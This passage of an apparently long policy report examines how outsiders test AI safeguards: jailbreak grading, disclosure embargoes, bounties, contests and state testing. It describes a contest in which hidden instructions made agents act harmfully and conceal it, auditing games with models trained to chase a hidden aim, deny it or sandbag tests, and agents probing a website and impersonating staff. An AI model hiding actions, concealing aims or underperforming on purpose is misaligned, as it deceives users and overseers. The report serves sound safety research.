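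If, with all else unchanged, the prompt only helped people find security holes that any free scanner would also find, its capability gain would be zero. Under Anthropic's rules, grading would stop there and the report would fall from CJS-4 to CJS-0. On CNAS's axes, only the "unlocks" assessment would fall. An official would still see that a public prompt can defeat the safeguards through long tasks, which could matter a great deal once a more capable model has the same weakness.

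The date of the report can have the same effect. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious security flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A grade can therefore depend almost entirely on which other tools the grader counts as available. Anthropic had used this kind of comparison to argue that the Amazon report was minor, and its draft makes it a general rule. The rule is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but it gives a company that grades reports on its own models a lot of room to decide the result. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, which would provide an independent check. Those agencies would also authorise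 publication, whereas FLARE-AI leaves that choice to the finder.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide scale for grading jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and scores them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would make it easier to notice when two companies grade the same jailbreak differently.

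### Publishing openly or waiting

The best argument for publishing a flaw is that a private report may achieve nothing. Barton-Cooper never received an answer. A new reporting channel did open within weeks of the public attention to Fable 5. Publication also warns other companies with the same weakness and lets customers and governments check what a developer claims about its safeguards.

Anthropic notes that software security experts have long believed responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. This argument for openness is weaker for the exact wording of a jailbreak. When a software flaw becomes public, thousands of organisations can install a repair or switch off the affected program. But only a chatbot's developer can repair its safeguards, and the finder can send the developer the wording privately. The other people who need the details are mainly researchers and rival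 developers, and the finder can reach them without telling everyone.

Delaying disclosure matters most when a model's answer could help someone kill many people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks, and they think it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed the flaw. They prefer an embargo of a few months to indefinite secrecy. The finder can warn other affected parties during the embargo, then publish without the most dangerous details.

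An embargo is much less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can fix the copies already downloaded. Publishing a flaw does not guarantee a fix either, as the DeepSeek jailbreak posted on social media showed.

The severity scales could also affect whether a finder reports a flaw privately or publishes it. Both rate a secret jailbreak as less serious than a published one, which is reasonable because fewer people can use it. But if a company repaired flaws strictly in order of their scores, a finder who reported a flaw privately would wait longer for a repair than one who posted the same flaw online. A fixed deadline for each repair would reduce this incentive to publish early.

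## Paying for and organising adversarial review

A reporting channel is useful only after somebody has found a flaw, and someone has to pay for the time spent looking for it. The table gives the usual terms of the main arrangements, though individual programmes differ.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the target | Access | Who may publish | What it has found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bounty | The builder | The builder | Black-box | Usually nobody without the builder's consent | Mostly unpublished |
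| Prize contest | Builders and state institutes | The organiser and sponsors | Black-box | The organiser | Successful attacks on all 13 models in one contest |
| State institute | Taxpayers | The institute, if the company cooperates | Black-box to partly white-box | The institute, within its agreements | A way past the safeguards of every system AISI had tested by late 2025 |
| Research grant | Foundations and governments | The researcher | Mostly open-weight models | The researcher | The truth probe's failure on negated sentences |
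| Non-profit tester | Donors, and some clients | The tester or client | Black-box, or more by agreement | The tester, unless a contract forbids it | Jailbreaks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Commercial tester | Usually the client | Usually the client | Whatever the client grants | Usually the client | Conversations that defeated circuit breakers and Cygnet |

### What company bounties cover

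OpenAI increased its bounties in November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a critical flaw in a product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. The increase applies to security bugs in the company's software, not to prompts that get ChatGPT to explain how to make a weapon.

Two other programmes cover safety failures. One is the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March. It covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, agents that take harmful actions, and leaks of company secrets, but not jailbreaks. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that its top payment is $7,500, less than a thirteenth of the top base payment for a security bug.

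OpenAI runs a separate private, confidential programme for biological weapons jailbreaks. In July OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions without triggering the company's moderation.

OpenAI said in 2023 that its first bounty left out safety problems because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. That explains the exclusion better than it explains the prices, because a hijacked agent that leaks a customer's email can do as much damage as many security bugs. OpenAI now accepts that such flaws belong in a bounty.

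Even $50,000 may not be much for the work involved. In Anthropic's public demonstration of 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of combined effort. At that rate, the prize comes to roughly $13.50 per hour of searching by all participants, and one person gets all of it. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that a bounty mostly attracts people who enjoy the work or expect to be much better at it than average.

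Small prizes can attract many people. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 study, estimates that ordinary bug bounties draw about one participant for every $50 of prize money. OpenAI's 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits and drew 1,500 entries. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI had learned nothing valuable from the entries, and mostly blamed the contest's design.

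Sorting the entries costs money too. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, split its bug bounty into public and private programmes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Private programmes avoid this problem but exclude unknown amateurs.

### Prize contests

Gray Swan, the start-up behind circuit breakers, also runs the best-documented contests. In late 2025 it invited the public to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and code the agents would read. AISI and several AI companies sponsored the contest and helped design the tasks. To succeed at most tasks, an attacker had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then conceal it in its final answer to the user.

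Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes totalled $40,000, less than $5 per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs.

The number of successful attacks kept rising with the number of attempts, so the contest ended before people ran out of attacks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and many of the 8,648 successful attacks are probably variations on a few ideas. Contestants could also see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't. The researchers treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks of this kind.

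The paper ranked models from companies that employed several of its authors. As a safeguard, contestants saw each model under a random name, so they could not go easy on a sponsor. The sponsors also let the ranking be published with the models' real names, but they kept most of the attacks private. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and its US counterpart received the full set. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, chosen because they had not worked on any closed model.

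Gray Swan had run the contest six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes a model from Reflection AI, one of the later sponsors. The next contest, in October, offered $300,000 from Reflection, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

More money may not bring more testers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the testing, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best contestants to paid testing. It also runs private contests for AI companies, where testers sign confidentiality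 agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails.

### State institutes

The British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026. A state institute can pay specialists for months of work that may find nothing, which no bounty does. It also has to keep replacing its tests. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. That test measures hacking ability rather than safeguards, but AISI has to pay for both kinds of testing.

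Public money guarantees neither access nor complete independence. Companies give AISI access voluntarily, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 without AISI's usual test. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) welcomes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. Although AISI does not receive the credits, they give the government that funds it another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

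The US centre's position is weaker. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the centre would move to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny organisation with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing research. CAISSI may still find flaws and report them to companies privately, but outsiders can no longer check its work, and the White House has its own interest in the findings.

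### Grants and hired testers

Grants give researchers the most freedom, because the funder usually has no product to protect and does not choose the result. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The 21 topics included jailbreaks and unlearning that withstands attack. AISI's Challenge Fund opened the following month with £5 million and offered up to £200,000 a project for work on safeguards and other subjects.

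These calls do not separate developing techniques from looking for flaws in them. A grant for unlearning research can pay for either a new method or a test of an old one, and the new method is often the more attractive proposal. Grants also pay for time and computers but do not provide access to closed models, which helps explain why academics have mostly re-tested open ones.

Non-profit testers such as FAR.AI are funded by both donations and work for developers, while commercial testers depend more directly on clients. Gray Swan sells testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and publishes results for their models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports and states that the company publishes every result. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which is sensible but means that readers have to trust the scores.

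Companies also hire outsiders to test their security. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its systems. Like the larger bounties, this work is meant more to protect the company's platforms than to limit what its models will tell a user.

Outside testing also carries risks for bystanders. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October during an evaluation that involved the firm Trajectory Labs. AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they did not reach any private data.

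### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring adversarial review. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but they may do it themselves. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. They may skip outside testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for evaluators early enough and found none. They also promise to give some outside researchers free access after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing in good faith.

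Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines and evaluate models itself. A company that rejects the code must still meet the Act's requirements, but can try to demonstrate compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

American state AI laws mainly require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they use outside assessors, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

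New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must register, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

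The reports will do little to inform outsiders, because the law exempts them from public records requests (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The incidents the law lists involve deaths, injuries or very large losses, so a jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone is hurt would probably not count.

New York has also put $55 million into a research centre at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could become a new kind of state institute run by academics, but the plan does not specify what access companies must give it. At a city council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to hold back a model that failed independent safety tests, according to the Chinese-language news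 report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

There is no equivalent federal duty. The pact that President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies announced in September is voluntary (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

### A flaw hidden on purpose

Under all these arrangements, when testers find nothing, nobody knows whether the technique is sound or the testers missed something. Anthropic tried a way round this in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, one team put a flaw into a model and others had to find it.

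The first team began by training the model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate does not belong. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. It had in effect acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, even when this made its answers worse for the user. Finally, the team trained it not to admit that it had this aim.

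Four other teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its hidden aim or how it had acquired that aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and found the aim by studying the data and the model's behaviour and activations. The fourth could only send prompts, and failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the samples of training data, so an outside tester with full access to the weights but not the data might have done much worse.

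Four teams are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. In a later game, the first team trained some models to do deliberately badly on tests, and the searchers had to find them. The searchers lost, and according to *AuditBench* (2026), black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

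*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the report on that game, describes the design's limits. The game used ten models and one searching team, which could not play again once it knew the answers. Several methods looked promising only after the searchers knew which models were holding back. AI agents can play such games repeatedly, but at that time people were still better at finding the flaw.

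It is also unclear whether planted flaws resemble natural ones, as it was with Anthropic's sleeper agents. Even so, the auditing game measures how well testers find flaws, which no bounty does. A company that reports that outside testers found no flaws could also report how many planted flaws the same people found.

### Years of attack before approval

Cryptographers have used adversarial review for much longer. In December 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, invited anyone to propose encryption and signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break. It accepted 69 proposals as complete, each with a full public description and working code, and anyone could attack them. NIST narrowed the field to 26 candidates in 2019 and 15 in 2020, and published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

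NIST did not pay people to attack the candidates. Academics could publish a break as a significant result, and each candidate's designers had good reason to attack the others. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research showed that a laptop could recover a secret key in a weekend for Rainbow, one of the signature finalists.

SIKE lasted longer. Its security depended on how hard it was to find a secret map between two mathematical curves. For the method to work, each side also had to publish where its map sent certain points. Cryptographers knew this gave attackers extra information, and some had used it to break weakened variants, but nobody had found a way to use it against SIKE itself. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study.

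Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published a way to break SIKE. They used the extra points and a theorem from 1997 to check guesses about the secret map one small step at a time. Their program recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. Microsoft, which employed some of SIKE's designers, had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a much smaller version, and the program broke it in about six minutes. The designers soon acknowledged that SIKE was insecure.

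The case supports long public review, because SIKE would have passed if NIST had stopped at five years. SIKE never became a standard, so few people depended on it when it failed. But the case also shows the limits of review. Researchers had been studying the underlying method since 2011 without finding the flaw, and the theorem used to break it was even older.

AI safety techniques would be harder to test in this way. When an attack recovers a cipher's key, anyone can confirm it by running the program, but people and automated judges disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A company may also replace a model several times a year, while a cipher stays the same as people attack it. Organisers of AI reviews could still do as NIST did by fixing the claim in advance, publishing everything an attacker needs, and having no candidate of their own to protect.

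### Money that the builder does not control

The most common proposal is to stop builders paying for tests of their own techniques. A builder that runs its own bounty decides what is in scope, what counts as a success and who may talk about it, and a person who would otherwise have published a flaw may accept money to keep it quiet. Rethink Priorities preferred a bounty in which an independent body decides what counts as dangerous behaviour and awards the public prizes of up to $1 million for demonstrating it. It estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months.

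Critics can reply that every payer has interests, so changing the payer only changes the bias. The recent history of the US centre supports them, and a foundation can also favour testers who share its view of AI. This is a good reason not to rely on one source of money, least of all the builder, who has the most to lose from a bad result. Several modest funders with different interests would be safer than one large one, because a state institute, a foundation and a rival company are unlikely to want to hide the same flaw.

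Even with separate funding, an independent body cannot look inside a closed model unless the company agrees or the law requires it. Of the arrangements described here, only the European code is meant to address both funding and access, and it has broad exceptions.

### A test period before the claim

Builders could also let outsiders attack a technique for a fixed time before publishing a claim that it works. The twelve failures in the earlier table give a rough idea of how long that period should be. Outsiders found six of them within three months of the claim and nine within four. The last three took seven months or more.

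These figures probably make the idea look better than it is. Finders chose those techniques partly because the published claims had drawn attention to them, and a quiet test period might attract nobody. NIST avoided this problem by making its competition prestigious. A conference or funder could do something similar by inviting builders to submit their techniques at the same time and encouraging them to attack each other's.

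The review period only has to delay a company's claims about a new safeguard, not the model's release. The company could release the model on schedule, describe the safeguard as untested by outsiders, and change the description later. Companies will object to the delay, since they would lose some advertising and a few months is a long time when they release new models so often. SIKE also shows that no practical period is long enough to catch every flaw. The argument for delaying the release itself is stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

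### Paying people who find nothing

Bounties pay only for finding flaws, so a researcher who spends a month testing a sound technique earns nothing and usually publishes nothing. Others may then repeat the work, and readers see only the techniques that failed. Paying for well-documented null results would correct this. It would matter most to independent researchers, because salaried and contracted testers already get paid whether or not they find a flaw.

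If people were paid for reporting failed attempts, they could collect the money without trying. Such reports are easy to write, and an AI agent can produce a hundred of them. Paying for successful breaks can be abused too, because it encourages people to pursue whatever the judge will accept. Many of the top-scoring entrants in Anthropic's first bounty relied on reworded questions and very long answers.

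Planted flaws would help with the first problem. Suppose the organisers hide ten flaws in a test system and a tester finds eight. If a real flaw is about as hard to find, that tester would miss it 20% of the time, and two such testers working independently would both miss it 4% of the time. A tester who finds none of the planted flaws would not be paid for a null result. However, real flaws may not be as easy to find as planted ones, because organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of. Funders could reduce the second problem by agreeing the grading rules beforehand and having people check the winning entries.

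### Inside access for approved outsiders

Techniques such as probes and unlearning need white-box tests, and the auditing game suggests that access to training data can matter as much as access to weights. Companies worry that each additional person with access makes a leak of the weights more likely. That worry is reasonable, since anyone with the leaked weights could train away the model's safeguards.

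But outsiders rarely need a copy of the weights. Rethink Priorities suggested letting trusted testers do specific things, such as view activations or fine-tune a model, through a system that the company runs. OpenAI has already given AISI unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of its internal monitors. This kind of access takes staff time, and testers still depend on the company's tools working correctly, but the company keeps the weights.

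Vetting can also exclude useful reviewers, a problem that better security cannot fix. In 2023, a committee choosing experts would probably have passed over two philosophers who study belief, and in 2024 it would probably have passed over a lawyer from Melbourne. Approved access therefore works better alongside public contests than in place of them.

### Testing the layers together

Companies increasingly answer criticism of one safeguard by pointing to the others, such as the classifiers and account monitoring that back up a model's refusals. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine when this reasoning works. If ten techniques each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

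Real systems lie somewhere in between, and a small overlap is enough to matter. Suppose that in 2% of cases some shared condition defeats every layer, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. The chance that all n layers fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × qⁿ

where q is each layer's chance of failing when the shared condition is absent. To keep each layer's overall failure rate at 10%, q has to be about 0.082. Two layers then fail together 2.7% of the time, and ten layers 2.0%. Eight extra layers have bought almost nothing, because the shared condition sets a floor.

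Dung and Mai examine seven AI safety techniques to see which might fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. The three techniques that are easiest to use with today's models, including training from human feedback, share nearly all their weaknesses. Representation engineering, the family that includes circuit breakers, has fewer weaknesses, and different ones. Dung and Mai suggest combining it with AI debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge.

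They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it needs checking. Their table marks one method, iterated amplification, as safe from both deception and collusion between AI systems, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out classifiers and monitoring, the extra layers that companies now rely on most. None of the seven conditions covers a patient human attacker, the kind that defeated circuit breakers. The general argument still holds, but the table is a poor guide to which safeguards a company should combine.

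Attacking real combinations of defences would give better evidence. Anthropic's current system combines a probe and a classifier because they tend to make different mistakes, which is the right thing to measure. But even if their mistakes on ordinary traffic are independent, an attacker may find an input that gets past both. A tester would therefore need to attack the whole system, then switch off one layer at a time to see what each contributed.

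Combinations of safety techniques are hard to test because there are so many. Seven techniques can form 21 pairs and 120 groups of two or more, and an adaptive attack on even one defence takes skilled work. Testers only need to try the few combinations that a company uses in its products. The company has to tell them which ones those are and let them switch the techniques off, which no outsider can do through a chat window.
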